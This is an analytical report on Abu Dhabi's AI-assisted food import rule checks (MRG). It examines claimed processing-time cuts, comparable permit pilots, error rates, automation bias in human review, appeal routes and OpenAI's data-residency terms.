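The "use cases currently active across 40 government entities" that CairoScene mentions probably belong to Abu Dhabi's whole AI programme, not to MRG, because similar counts predate the launch. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) reported more than 100 uses in over 40 entities on 30 September 2025, before the partnership with OpenAI began, according to Essaid. Wesam Lootah of DGE gave almost the same figure on 2 October 2026, a month before the launch, in an interview with Yovchev (*TAMM & AI in Government*, 2026).

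The figure of "more than 100" did not change between 2025 and 2026, which is odd for a programme that is supposed to be growing quickly. The actual number could have risen from 101 to 190, or officials may be repeating an old minimum. The number of planned uses is also unclear. In February, DGE appeared to include the live uses in its total of more than 200, while Lootah described the 200 as a further group still in development.

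These "use cases" also differ greatly in size. Lootah's examples include a system that gives more than 10,000 doctors a patient's information during a consultation, and another that monitors over 625 road cameras for hazards. But DGE expects its procurement work with Inception alone to produce about 25 uses, so some must be small functions within one piece of software. MRG could count as one use or several, and adding it to the total would reveal little about its importance.

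Abu Dhabi also plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its programme with Microsoft has a target of more than 1,000 agents across the public sector, for work such as processing documents, answering the public's questions and analysing policy (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). The government's description of MRG does not include any of these agents.

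### AutoGov

Residents are more likely to have used AutoGov, a TAMM function that handles recurring tasks for them. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched it on 14 October 2025 to renew licences, pay utility bills and book routine health appointments. Lootah told Yovchev that AutoGov detects when a licence is about to expire, checks that the holder is still eligible and coordinates with the government bodies involved.

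AutoGov is optional, and users set their own preferences. Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at DGE, described how it works for car registration in an interview with Rashid for Fortune: "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it." Not having to think about the task is convenient, but users may also forget what they agreed to. If they sell a car or move house, AutoGov could still be following last year's instructions unless TAMM prompts them to confirm their preferences.

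AutoGov handles applications for the applicant, while MRG helps the official who assesses them. Once MRG connects to TAMM, AutoGov could submit a licence renewal and MRG could check it, leaving the official as the only person involved. That would suit renewals where nothing has changed. But AutoGov already checks eligibility, which is close to the kind of question MRG is not supposed to decide alone. That check is consistent with the limit on MRG if AutoGov completes only renewals that plainly qualify and passes doubtful ones to an official. DGE did not explain in its launch statement what happens to doubtful renewals.

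### TAMM Global

Abu Dhabi also wants to sell its TAMM platform abroad. Al Bayan's *بتوجيهات خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. تأسيس "تم العالمية* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 DGE announced a company called TAMM Global, which will license the platform's design to other governments and help them set it up. Customers would adapt ready-made services to their own laws, which should be quicker than building a platform from scratch. The report doesn't name any customers.

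TAMM Global's role in Abu Dhabi may matter more for MRG. The law that created the company also makes it responsible for running and developing TAMM there, and lets it own the intellectual property connected with its platforms. Al Bayan describes it as an independent private-sector company. If MRG joins TAMM as planned, some applications will reach the government's rule checks through a company-run platform.

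DGE announced TAMM Global two weeks before MRG, and Al Bayan does not mention rule checking among the products for sale. Rule checking would be harder to export than an app. Another government could reuse the software and the method, but Abu Dhabi's converted food regulations would be of little use where the rules differ, so that government's own specialists would have to convert its laws and test the results.

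## Can processing times fall from days to minutes?

The processing time for a simple, complete application could fall from days to minutes if an official is free to approve it. Evidence from other governments suggests smaller reductions for services as a whole. Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published measured times from its food import pilot.

### The claim

The National's headline on Essaid's report of 6 November 2026 said the OpenAI deal would cut government processing times "from days to minutes". Three days earlier, CairoScene had made a narrower and more cautious prediction that routine approvals which used to need days of manual review "could be processed within minutes and around the clock". The official text in Gulf News does not mention processing times.

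Testing the claim would require knowing how long ADAFSA took to decide on a food import before MRG and how long it takes now. The food authority probably has both figures, since online systems normally record when an application arrives and when an official decides it.

The federal Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has made almost the same claim about its own services, in slightly more detail. Rasheed (2026) reported on 30 November, in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*, that the ministry had cut "some" transactions from five days to five minutes. The ministry also linked 15 services and removed 275 fields from its forms, so part of the saving may have come from asking fewer questions rather than from AI. Rasheed does not report how many transactions "some" covers or how the ministry timed them. The ministry's employees supposedly save 14,600 working hours a year,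 roughly the work of eight or nine people. That total is exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so it looks more like an estimate than a count.

### Where the days go

End-to-end time runs from when an applicant submits a form to the final decision. It includes waiting for an official, checking the documents, obtaining anything missing, and signing off.

In a hypothetical case, a food import application waits two days before an official opens it. The official spends 25 minutes on the documents and finds that a certificate is missing. The importer takes a day to send it, and the file waits another day before the official returns to it and approves it in five minutes. The whole process takes four days, including 30 minutes of the official's work.

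If software does the 25-minute check in one minute, it directly saves 24 minutes out of four days. It helps far more by detecting the missing certificate on the first day and by freeing officials' time so that fewer files wait. But it can't make a foreign authority issue a certificate sooner or speed up a laboratory test on the food.

Building permits in Honolulu show how little of the processing time can be spent on review. Before reviewers began using CivCheck, an AI tool that checks building plans, they spent about 60 to 90 minutes on each plan, according to Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits* (2025). Projects in the city's comparison group, which did not use the tool, averaged 73 days and 3.4 rounds of review. Even at 90 minutes a round, that is about five hours of one reviewer's time. Other agencies also have to approve the plans, so the total is higher, but most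 of the 73 days must have been spent waiting or redrawing.

Abu Dhabi's economic development department has found the same problem in its own services. *How Abu Dhabi aims to halve the time* (Varghese, 2026) explains that a restaurant may have its business licence and still be waiting for the clearances it needs to open. Hamad Sayah Al Mazrouei, the department's undersecretary, said that a single service can be efficient while "the overall journey can still be slow". The department and 15 other local and federal bodies now aim to cut the time between licensing and opening by an average of 53 percent in five sectors, including food, healthcare and education.

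The 53 percent target is much more modest than "days to minutes", a cut of more than 99 percent, because it covers the whole wait rather than one check. Many of the methods are ordinary reorganisation. The department has merged nine documents into one template, dropped some inspections it considered unnecessary, and looked for steps that can run at the same time. It has not published how many days each sector takes now, so outsiders will find it hard to verify the 53 percent cut.

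### How a faster check can remove a queue

The strongest case for the claim is that an application can wait days for half an hour of work, even when no official is slow. Suppose an office has ten officials, each with 420 minutes a day for applications. At 30 minutes a case, they can handle 140 cases a day. If 150 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 70 working days, 700 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits five working days before an official starts on their case.

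Suppose software does the checking and an official needs only five minutes to sign off each case. The same ten people could handle 840 cases a day if none needed a full manual review. Some still will, and if a quarter do, the average time per case is 11.25 minutes and the office can handle about 373 a day.

| Share of cases needing the full 30 minutes | Average minutes per case | Cases the office can handle each day |
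|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 140 |
| Half | 17.5 | 240 |
| A quarter | 11.25 | 373 |
| None | 5 | 840 |

With 150 cases arriving each day, officials who complete 373 a day clear the backlog of 700 in a little over three days. After that, an official can often deal with a routine application soon after it arrives. The applicant's wait has fallen from five days to minutes, although the software saved only 25 minutes of work on each routine case. The remaining five minutes of work may not be enough for a careful decision.

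But the office could have stopped its backlog growing without AI. Adding an eleventh official would have raised its capacity to 154 cases a day, and trimming two minutes from each case would have raised it to 150. If Abu Dhabi reports that a long queue has disappeared, that will be good news for applicants but weak evidence of how much work the AI does. The time officials spend on each case would be a better measure.

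The improvement also depends on what the government does with the time it saves. In the example, 150 cases now take only 40 percent of the officials' day, so a manager might reasonably move some officials to other work. Six officials can handle 224 cases a day, which leaves a comfortable margin, but with four the limit is 149 and the queue starts growing again.

More people may also apply. *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (Caires, 2026) reports that applications for building permits in the city have risen by 34 percent since it launched its new permit system in 2025, and that the backlog has grown despite the AI tools. The easier system may or may not have caused the increase. The same rise in the invented office would bring 201 applications a day, and the office would need at least six officials to keep up.

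### Can approvals happen around the clock?

Software can check applications at any hour, but an official has to make the final decision, so MRG can approve applications on nights and weekends only if Abu Dhabi has officials working then.

If an importer submits an application at 10 p.m., the software might finish checking it at 10.02. An official who starts work at 8 a.m. could approve it at 8.05, about ten hours after submission. The overnight check still helps if a document is missing, because the importer can send it before the official arrives.

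Applications that arrive overnight also delay those that arrive in the morning. Suppose the invented office receives its 150 applications evenly over 24 hours, works for seven of those hours and handles them in the order they arrive. About 106 would be waiting when it opens. Even with the AI check, the officials would need a little over two hours to catch up, so only applications that arrive between mid-morning and closing time would be processed "within minutes".

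Dubai's municipality took a different approach in August 2026, when it announced a system that will issue building permits for villas "without human intervention", except in exceptional cases, which will be reviewed manually. Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days to minutes*, reported that the system would read the drawings, check them against the building code and assess whether the structure is stable. Permit times would fall from days to minutes, the same reduction The National claimed for Abu Dhabi. In Dubai, the applicant's whole wait could plausibly be that short, even at night, because routine permits won't need an employee's approval.

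Dubai has not yet shown that its plan works. The plan has three phases over 26 weeks, ending in early February 2027 if the municipality began on the day of the announcement. Engineering consultancies are to try the system before the full launch. The results will be useful to Abu Dhabi, which also plans AI checks on construction permits. If permits take minutes in Dubai and a day in Abu Dhabi, at least part of the difference will come from having a person make the decision.

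### What TAMM's figures show

Many of Abu Dhabi's government transactions were already fast before MRG. TAMM 3.0, the version of the services app before its October 2025 relaunch, completed 73 percent of transactions "instantly" and cut customer visits by 90 percent, according to Arab News' *Abu Dhabi partners with Microsoft, G42*. In October 2026 Wesam Lootah of DGE told Yovchev that TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year, 96 percent of them "completed autonomously".

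The 73 and 96 percent figures measure different things, so they do not show that the share of instant transactions has risen. "Instantly" describes how long a transaction takes, while "autonomously" presumably means that no official handles it. A licence renewal that runs by itself overnight is autonomous but not instant. Neither term is defined, so nobody outside the government can tell whether TAMM became faster between the two reports.

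The remaining 4 percent of the 17 million transactions comes to 680,000 a year, or nearly 1,900 a day. These are probably the slowest cases, because they need an official. Neither source gives their average time.

Both percentages also depend on what counts as a transaction. TAMM handles parking fines and utility bills as well as permits, and almost any website can process a payment instantly. Suppose 16 million of the 17 million transactions were payments and other simple requests, all completed without an official, and the other million were applications for approval. TAMM could then report 96 percent autonomous completion even if officials still handled 680,000 of the million approvals, or 68 percent. The real share could be much lower, but it can't be worked out from the headline percentage.

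Both figures predate MRG's launch, so neither measures its effect. If TAMM already completes most simple transactions by itself, MRG's main opportunity is in the approvals that still need an official, which offer fewer easy ways to save time.

### Seattle: faster on paper

Several American cities have tried AI checks on building permits. Building plans are harder to check than import certificates, so the results may understate what MRG can do with food. But these trials are among the closest comparisons available, because officials still make the decisions in most of them.

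Seattle tested CivCheck between March and October 2025. The tool uses AI to read plans and forms, then applies fixed rules to the information, a mixed design much like the one that would suit MRG. Before submitting their plans, applicants would run them through the tool and correct any mistakes it found.

For the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, staff compared the tool's results with their own reviews of small residential projects. They then modelled how much time the tool would have saved, first with the checks used in the test and then with a wider set.

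| Stage | Actual median | Modelled, with the tested checks | Modelled, with wider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial screening for missing or incomplete documents | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Full review of the plans | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

These are estimates of what would have happened, and they assume applicants fix every error the tool finds. The report recommends a larger trial of the initial screening, where the tool could save about 46 days. Applicants would still wait almost four months for the full review, even under the optimistic estimate.

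Permitting is slow partly because an application goes back to the applicant whenever reviewers find something wrong, and each round takes about a month. In 29 applications, staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back during the initial screening. The AI tool CivCheck was set up to check for 55 of these and found 48, or 87 percent of the problems it covered but only 53 percent of the total. An applicant who fixes only the problems it finds may still have to go through another round for the rest. According to the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), the tool saves the most time when it catches everything, so coverage matters as much as accuracy.

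The full review also involves an average of six teams working at the same time, and it ends only when the slowest finishes. If the zoning team needs 20 days and the drainage team 30, cutting the zoning check to five minutes saves the applicant no time. Food imports could face the same limit. If Abu Dhabi Customs needs two days to clear a container, a one-minute check by the food authority won't get the goods to the importer any sooner.

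### Honolulu: faster in practice, for a few

The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting reports results from real applications in *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*. Projects that used CivCheck spent an average of 32.5 days in review, compared with 73 days for those that did not. Reviewers asked for an average of 7.7 corrections instead of 23.5, and review rounds fell from 3.4 to 1.4.

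The 40.5-day saving comes from comparing only 19 projects that used CivCheck with 17 that did not. Applicants also chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more experienced or more careful, and their plans might have passed quickly anyway. A fair test would have chosen at random which applicants used the tool.

Applicants also now spend some of the time before the official clock starts. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *Getting Started With CivCheck* advises applicants to begin using the tool a few weeks before they plan to submit. If this adds three weeks of preparation, the real saving is 19.5 days, less than half the reported figure. The extra work may still be worthwhile, since applicants would have had to correct many of the same mistakes later.

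Later figures from Honolulu will be difficult to compare with these. The city began giving CivCheck users priority in the queue, which would speed up their applications even if the tool did nothing. Then, from 1 September 2026, it required the tool for eligible residential projects, so similar projects without it will become rare. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept 1* repeated the 40.5-day saving as a reason to expect more.

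Citywide results are more mixed. *Honolulu Building Permits Moving Faster For Homes, Slower For Businesses* (Leonard, 2026) reports that the median wait for a new building permit fell from four months to two and a half after Honolulu introduced its new permit software, HNL Build, in August 2025. CivCheck can't explain much of that drop, because it didn't open to applicants until December and just over 50 applications had used it by the time the city announced the priority queue. One applicant told Newsday that the most frustrating part was HNL Build's prescreening stage, where small glitches and technical errors unrelated to the building code added time.

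The median also leaves out many of the people who wait longest. Only 30 percent of those who applied after the new system took effect had a permit within eight months, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Since most applicants were still without a permit by then, the median of two and a half months presumably covers only permits the city had issued. Abu Dhabi could produce a similarly flattering number by timing only the imports that MRG checked successfully and leaving out those sent to an official for a full review.

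### Los Angeles: a slow check and a bold forecast

Los Angeles County offers an AI check called eCheck to people rebuilding their homes after a disaster. When the pilot began, LA County (2025) warned that results might take up to 10 business days, so an AI check may take days rather than minutes, at least while the system is new. As of January 2026, the tool could not check structural plans, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so people had to review those (LA County, 2026).

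A later presentation from LA County nevertheless includes a forecast that the technology can reduce permit times from 12 months to "instant" where a city lets the software approve plans by itself, or to up to one or two months if one human review remains. These figures describe what the product might achieve in general and were not measured in Los Angeles. Even this optimistic forecast allows for a wait of weeks when a person reviews the plans, and MRG keeps that review.

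## What happens when the AI check is wrong?

If MRG gets an application wrong and no official notices, an importer may lose a sound shipment, or unsafe food may reach the shops. Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published an error rate for the food import pilot, so nobody outside the government can tell how often MRG makes mistakes. But the kinds of mistake are fairly predictable, and experiments elsewhere give some idea of how well people catch them.

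### The three safeguards

CairoScene describes three protections: each assessment links to the clause it is based on, officials are responsible for the final decision, and the government does not intend MRG to decide high-stakes cases by itself.

All three depend on how carefully officials review the assessments. A link to a clause helps only if someone opens it. Being responsible for a decision gives an official a reason to check, but not necessarily the time or information to do it well. If an official approves a serious case without reading it, the software has in effect made the decision.

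Wesam Lootah of DGE told Yovchev in October that the government explicitly decides, for each use of AI, where the software supports a professional and where the human keeps full authority. DGE has not published those decisions for MRG, so outsiders don't know whether an official must look at the importer's documents before approving a shipment or can accept a list of passed checks.

### Four kinds of mistake

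The imaginary consignment of French cheese can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Mistake | Example | Would the link to the clause reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule translated wrongly | The code demands two thirds of the shelf life, but the regulation demands half | Yes, if the official compares the clause with the result |
| Document misread | The software reads 3 October as 10 March | No, because the clause is correct and the mistake is in the date |
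| Wrong rule applied | The software applies a rule for fresh milk | Usually, if the official knows the regulations |
| Rule does not fit the case | The cheese has 40 percent of its shelf life left, but guests at a trade fair will eat it that weekend | No, because the software has applied the right rule correctly |

The link is most useful when the mistake is about the rule itself. If the AI has misread a date, the link could even make matters worse, because a genuine clause number makes the assessment look well founded.

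It also can't reveal a rule that the software missed. Suppose that cheese made from raw milk needs an extra laboratory test, and the software fails to detect the words "raw milk" on the label. The assessment then lists four rules, all satisfied and all with working links. An official would have to know that there should be a fifth rule to spot the gap.

The trade fair cheese is a different problem, because the official also needs the legal power to make an exception. Officials are supposed to judge complex cases themselves, but someone first has to recognise that a case is complex. On the form, cheese for a tasting looks the same as cheese for a supermarket unless the form has a field for its purpose.

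### What a good check still misses

In this invented example, ADAFSA receives 10,000 applications, 500 of which break a rule. The software catches 95 percent of those 500 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Meets every rule | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 760 | 9,240 | 10,000 |

The software is right in 96.9 percent of cases, but a program that passed every application without reading it would be right in 95 percent. Any accuracy figure Abu Dhabi publishes for MRG will therefore mean little unless the government reports missed violations and false alarms separately.

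More than a third of the flags are false alarms. The software wrongly flags only 3 percent of sound applications, but sound applications far outnumber faulty ones. Officials who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged shipments may start to dismiss warnings too quickly, including some of the 475 real ones.

For an importer, a false alarm means delay, storage fees and perhaps spoiled food. The importer notices at once and has good reason to complain. An official who looks at the documents can often correct the mistake the same day.

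A missed violation may be harmless, such as a slightly short shelf life, or dangerous. If the Arabic text on a label leaves out an ingredient, a customer with an allergy could become seriously ill. The importer has no reason to report an approved shipment, and the official believes it was fine. The mistake may be discovered only through a physical inspection, a laboratory test or an illness, and even then somebody would have to connect it with an approval weeks earlier.

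ADAFSA will therefore hear much more about the 285 false alarms than about the 25 missed violations. If it relies on complaints to improve the system, it will face steady pressure to make the checks more lenient. To find out what the software misses, ADAFSA has to recheck some applications that passed.

### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

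For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

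Reading an X-ray takes more judgement than comparing two dates, so officials at ADAFSA may do better. But violations that the software misses may still be hard for them to spot, because people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In the invented example, only about one in 370 of the applications that the software passes breaks a rule.

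The evidence is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. It found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. That is mildly reassuring about computers in particular, but an official who defers to software as much as to a trusted colleague will still let the software's mistakes through.

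Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks governments rely too much on this kind of review. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green studied 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the software company to the official who signed off. Green would make agencies show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

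The point about blame applies to MRG. An ADAFSA official is responsible for the decision, but probably did not choose the model, convert the regulations into code or set the time allowed for each case. If the code contains the wrong shelf-life threshold, the people who wrote and approved it are better placed than the official to prevent the mistake. At GITEX in December, Amr Kamel of Microsoft UAE said that AI can recommend and assist but the "human decides" (Pereira, 2026, *AI-native state*). This rule is sensible, but it also suits Microsoft, which sells AI, because it places responsibility for errors on the official.

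Green's argument about people's abilities is less convincing for simple document checks. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer to that, but an official can check a label to see when the cheese was made. People have a fair chance of catching mistakes in a rule check if it shows them the right information.

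### Can better review solve the problem?

One way to improve review is to make mistakes easy to see. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that explanations helped people reject wrong answers when they made a hard maze much easier to check, but made little difference when checking was already easy. For MRG, this suggests putting the clause, the extracted date and the photograph of the label on one screen. Adding a paragraph in which the model explains why it is right would be much less useful.

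Another method is to have officials form their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar techniques on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Another drawback is that an official who has already worked through the application has little use for the software's answer, except as a second opinion.

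Thorough review uses up the time that AI saves. If an official needs 30 minutes to check an application fully, checking all 10,000 takes 5,000 hours without AI. With AI, fully checking the 760 flagged applications takes 380 hours, but fully checking the 9,240 that passed as well would bring the total back to 5,000. If officials spend only five minutes on each application that passed, the total is 1,150 hours. Five minutes is probably enough to compare a few dates with a label, but not to search the regulations for a rule that the software missed.

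Al Naqbi (2026) argues in *We need AI to make government more human, not less* that AI will free Abu Dhabi's employees for more complex human tasks. Checking the AI could be one of them, if managers set aside time for it. At GITEX, Saud Al Dhawyani of DGE said that import clearance used to take days and now takes "just minutes", with a human still making the decision. Al Dhawyani also said that human accountability "needs to be strengthened". Pereira does not report how much of that time the official spends reviewing, or how often officials disagree with the software.

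Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything, but finding rare mistakes requires a large sample. If auditors thoroughly recheck 200 of the 9,240 applications that passed, there is a 58 percent chance that they find none of the 25 violations, and they could easily conclude that the system makes no mistakes. With 1,000 applications, that chance falls to about 6 percent, but the audit takes 500 hours. Auditors can do better by concentrating on newly converted rules and on foods where a mistake would be dangerous.

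Such a sample measures the software and the official together. To test the officials, ADAFSA could occasionally plant a wrong assessment and see whether anyone notices, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If officials caught 30 of 50 planted mistakes, ADAFSA could estimate that they would also catch about 15 of the 25 violations that the software missed. This test would cost very little and provide the kind of evidence that Green asks for. ADAFSA would have to ensure that a planted application never leads to the release of real food.

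Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published an accuracy test or audit of MRG. ADAFSA was the first UAE government entity to receive ISO 42001 certification, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture Authority first in sector to receive AI management ISO*. But the standard covers management procedures, such as those for recording mistakes, and an organisation can follow them well and still make many mistakes.

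### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals show how much harm automated checks can do when nobody corrects them. In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which began in the mid-2010s, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those with no income. The government then demanded money back, and the person had to prove that the debt was wrong.

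Robodebt's software encoded the law incorrectly. The law depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, but the software used an average. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The software used simple arithmetic rather than a language model, so a more capable model would not have prevented the error. Officials also kept the scheme running despite warnings that it was unlawful.

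The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits. Many had to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority used a model that scored applications by risk and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the system did not show them the reasons, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

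MRG's links to clauses would address that lack of reasons. But they would not have helped with the repayment demands, because officials and courts believed for years that the law required full repayment. A rule checker would have cited the clause and applied the same harsh interpretation faster.

Both schemes took money back from individuals, many of them poor, while MRG's pilot checks goods before they enter Abu Dhabi and mostly affects companies. MRG also checks applications against rules, whereas the Dutch model estimated who was likely to be making a mistake or cheating. MRG will resemble these schemes more if Abu Dhabi extends it to freelance licences, since a wrong refusal could then leave someone without their income.

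### Are officials trained to question the AI?

Abu Dhabi has a large programme to teach its employees about AI, but the published numbers are confusing:

- In August, DGE stated that over 95 percent of Abu Dhabi's more than 30,000 government employees had completed comprehensive AI training, according to بيومي (2026), in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.
- In October, The National's *AI works best when everyone is able to use it* (2026) mentioned plans to train 20,000 government employees.
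- The same week, CairoScene put the number at 23,000 by 2027, with courses that OpenAI, Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped to develop.

If 95 percent of 30,000 employees had already completed a course, only about 1,500 had not. Most people in the October figures must then be taking a further course under the new programme, unless the two counts define government employees differently. The 20,000 and 23,000 figures probably describe the same programme. Perhaps 20,000 people are due to finish by the end of 2026 and another 3,000 in 2027, or the smaller number may be an earlier or rounded figure.

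The training is part of AiNative, an initiative also open to citizens and residents, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026). Separately, the Department of Government Enablement offers training and certification with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes the federal government's own programme for more than 80,000 employees, who should not be counted in Abu Dhabi's total.

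None of these figures shows whether employees practise rejecting a wrong assessment. Learning to write good chatbot instructions is useful, but noticing that a production date is wrong is a different skill.

Even training in how to evaluate AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to assess AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, and the others scored 85 percent. The 73 percent average includes the three cases with good advice, so the effect on the three with mistakes was probably larger. The study shows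 that trained professionals can still follow bad advice. It was small and did not include untrained doctors, so it doesn't show that the training was useless.

### How can an applicant contest a decision?

Abu Dhabi does not appear to have announced an appeal procedure specifically for MRG. As with a decision made without AI, an importer would presumably complain to ADAFSA first and then, if necessary, go to Abu Dhabi's courts, which are separate from the federal ones. The launch coverage does not mention whether ADAFSA tells importers that AI checked their application, or whether it sends them the clause and facts behind a refusal.

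A new federal law addresses some of these questions, but only for the federal government. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reported on 8 December that federal bodies must tell people when AI played a substantive role in preparing a decision with legal consequences. They must also match human oversight to the risk, and may not let AI exercise discretionary powers. The law protects people's rights to file grievances, challenge decisions and request a review "in accordance with applicable laws". This wording seems to preserve existing rights rather than create a new appeal.

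ADAFSA belongs to the emirate's government, so the law does not cover its decisions. Abu Dhabi could adopt the same requirements for MRG, and the duty to inform people would be particularly useful. Without it, an importer whose cheese is refused may assume that the official found a real problem, and not check whether the software misread a date on the label.

Some applicants may not think to question the result. In a survey that Rashid cites, 86 percent of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53 percent across 28 other countries. Asked about trust, Ruba Al Hassan of DGE pointed to the government's record of keeping its promises. That trust may well be deserved, but the record doesn't show whether the government got a particular application right, and people who trust the government may report fewer of its mistakes.

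An appeal also has to be quick. The French cheese arrived with 71 days left before it expired. If the software misread the label and ADAFSA took three weeks to correct the mistake, the importer would have 50 days left to sell it. Fresh berries would spoil within those three weeks. For food, the most useful appeal would be a same-day review by a second official who looks at the original documents before seeing the AI's assessment.

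## Where is the data processed, and who controls the system?

MRG's AI model runs on computers inside the UAE, and the Abu Dhabi government owns the data the system generates. But OpenAI owns the model and has to obey American law wherever its computers are. The parties have not published their contract, so it is unclear how much of the other processing and storage takes place in the UAE.

### From the importer's form to the assessment

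The importer of the French cheese sends the documents to ADAFSA. The authority's software passes them, or the parts the model needs, to OpenAI's service. The model runs there on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and its answer goes back to the official who decides. The official announcement in Gulf News confirms only that the GPUs are in UAE data centres. It does not cover where ADAFSA keeps the application or runs the converted rules.

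CairoScene reports that the government keeps ownership of data generated through the system, that this data is not used to train AI models, and that the computing follows local cybersecurity requirements.

"Data generated through the system" clearly includes the assessments. It may not include the importer's certificate, which existed beforehand, or the converted rules, which are probably the most valuable thing the project produces. If Inception42 helped write those rules, the contract should specify whether it can sell them to another government.

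The promise about training is OpenAI's normal policy for business customers. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API, the channel that lets other software use the models, unless the customer opts in. CairoScene's wording is broader, because it would also bar Inception42 and, taken literally, ADAFSA from training a model on the applications. ADAFSA could still use old cases to test the system.

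### What inference residency covers

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. With OpenAI's inference residency, this happens on computers inside a given country or region. The UAE was the third place to get it, after the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees only that the GPU work on a customer's content stays in the region, so other processing may happen elsewhere. The table compares OpenAI's standard terms with what the announcement and CairoScene report about MRG.

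| Part of the process | OpenAI's standard terms | Reported for MRG |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | On GPUs in the UAE | On GPUs in the UAE |
| Extracting text from PDF and Word files | Possibly abroad | Nothing |
| Storing documents and answers | In the UAE, if the service needs to save them | Nothing |
| Logs for detecting abuse | No customer content, with some exceptions | Nothing |
| Account details, usage statistics and support requests | Possibly abroad | Nothing |
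| Training new models | Only if the customer opts in | No training |

The term on text extraction comes from OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. MRG more likely uses the API, which has separate rules with a different gap. Documents travel over the internet in encrypted form, and a server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. In its API documentation, OpenAI promises to decrypt them inside the region for the United States and Europe, but not for the UAE. An importer's certificate could therefore be briefly readable on a foreign server, even though the model runs in the UAE.

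OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include the customer's documents and the model's answers. Customers who choose the UAE region must first get approval for one of two settings that keep this content out of the logs. The stricter setting, Zero Data Retention, also stops the main API services from saving the content for later use. Photographs, such as those of food labels, require an "enhanced" version of either setting.

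Both settings have exceptions. If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for these settings. OpenAI may then keep content that its software flags, and its staff may read it.

Some less obvious information can also leave the country. Software often gives a model a template for its answer, with fields such as "production date" and "certificate number". OpenAI treats these templates as system data, which it may store anywhere. They would reveal which facts ADAFSA checks, but not the details of any shipment. OpenAI also treats support requests as system data, so an official who pasted part of an application into one might send it abroad.

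The parties have not disclosed whether OpenAI's engineers can see applications when they help fix a problem. Abu Dhabi may have negotiated stricter terms on this or any other item in the table. OpenAI invites customers who need more than GPU residency to discuss "broader compute residency options", which it is still developing.

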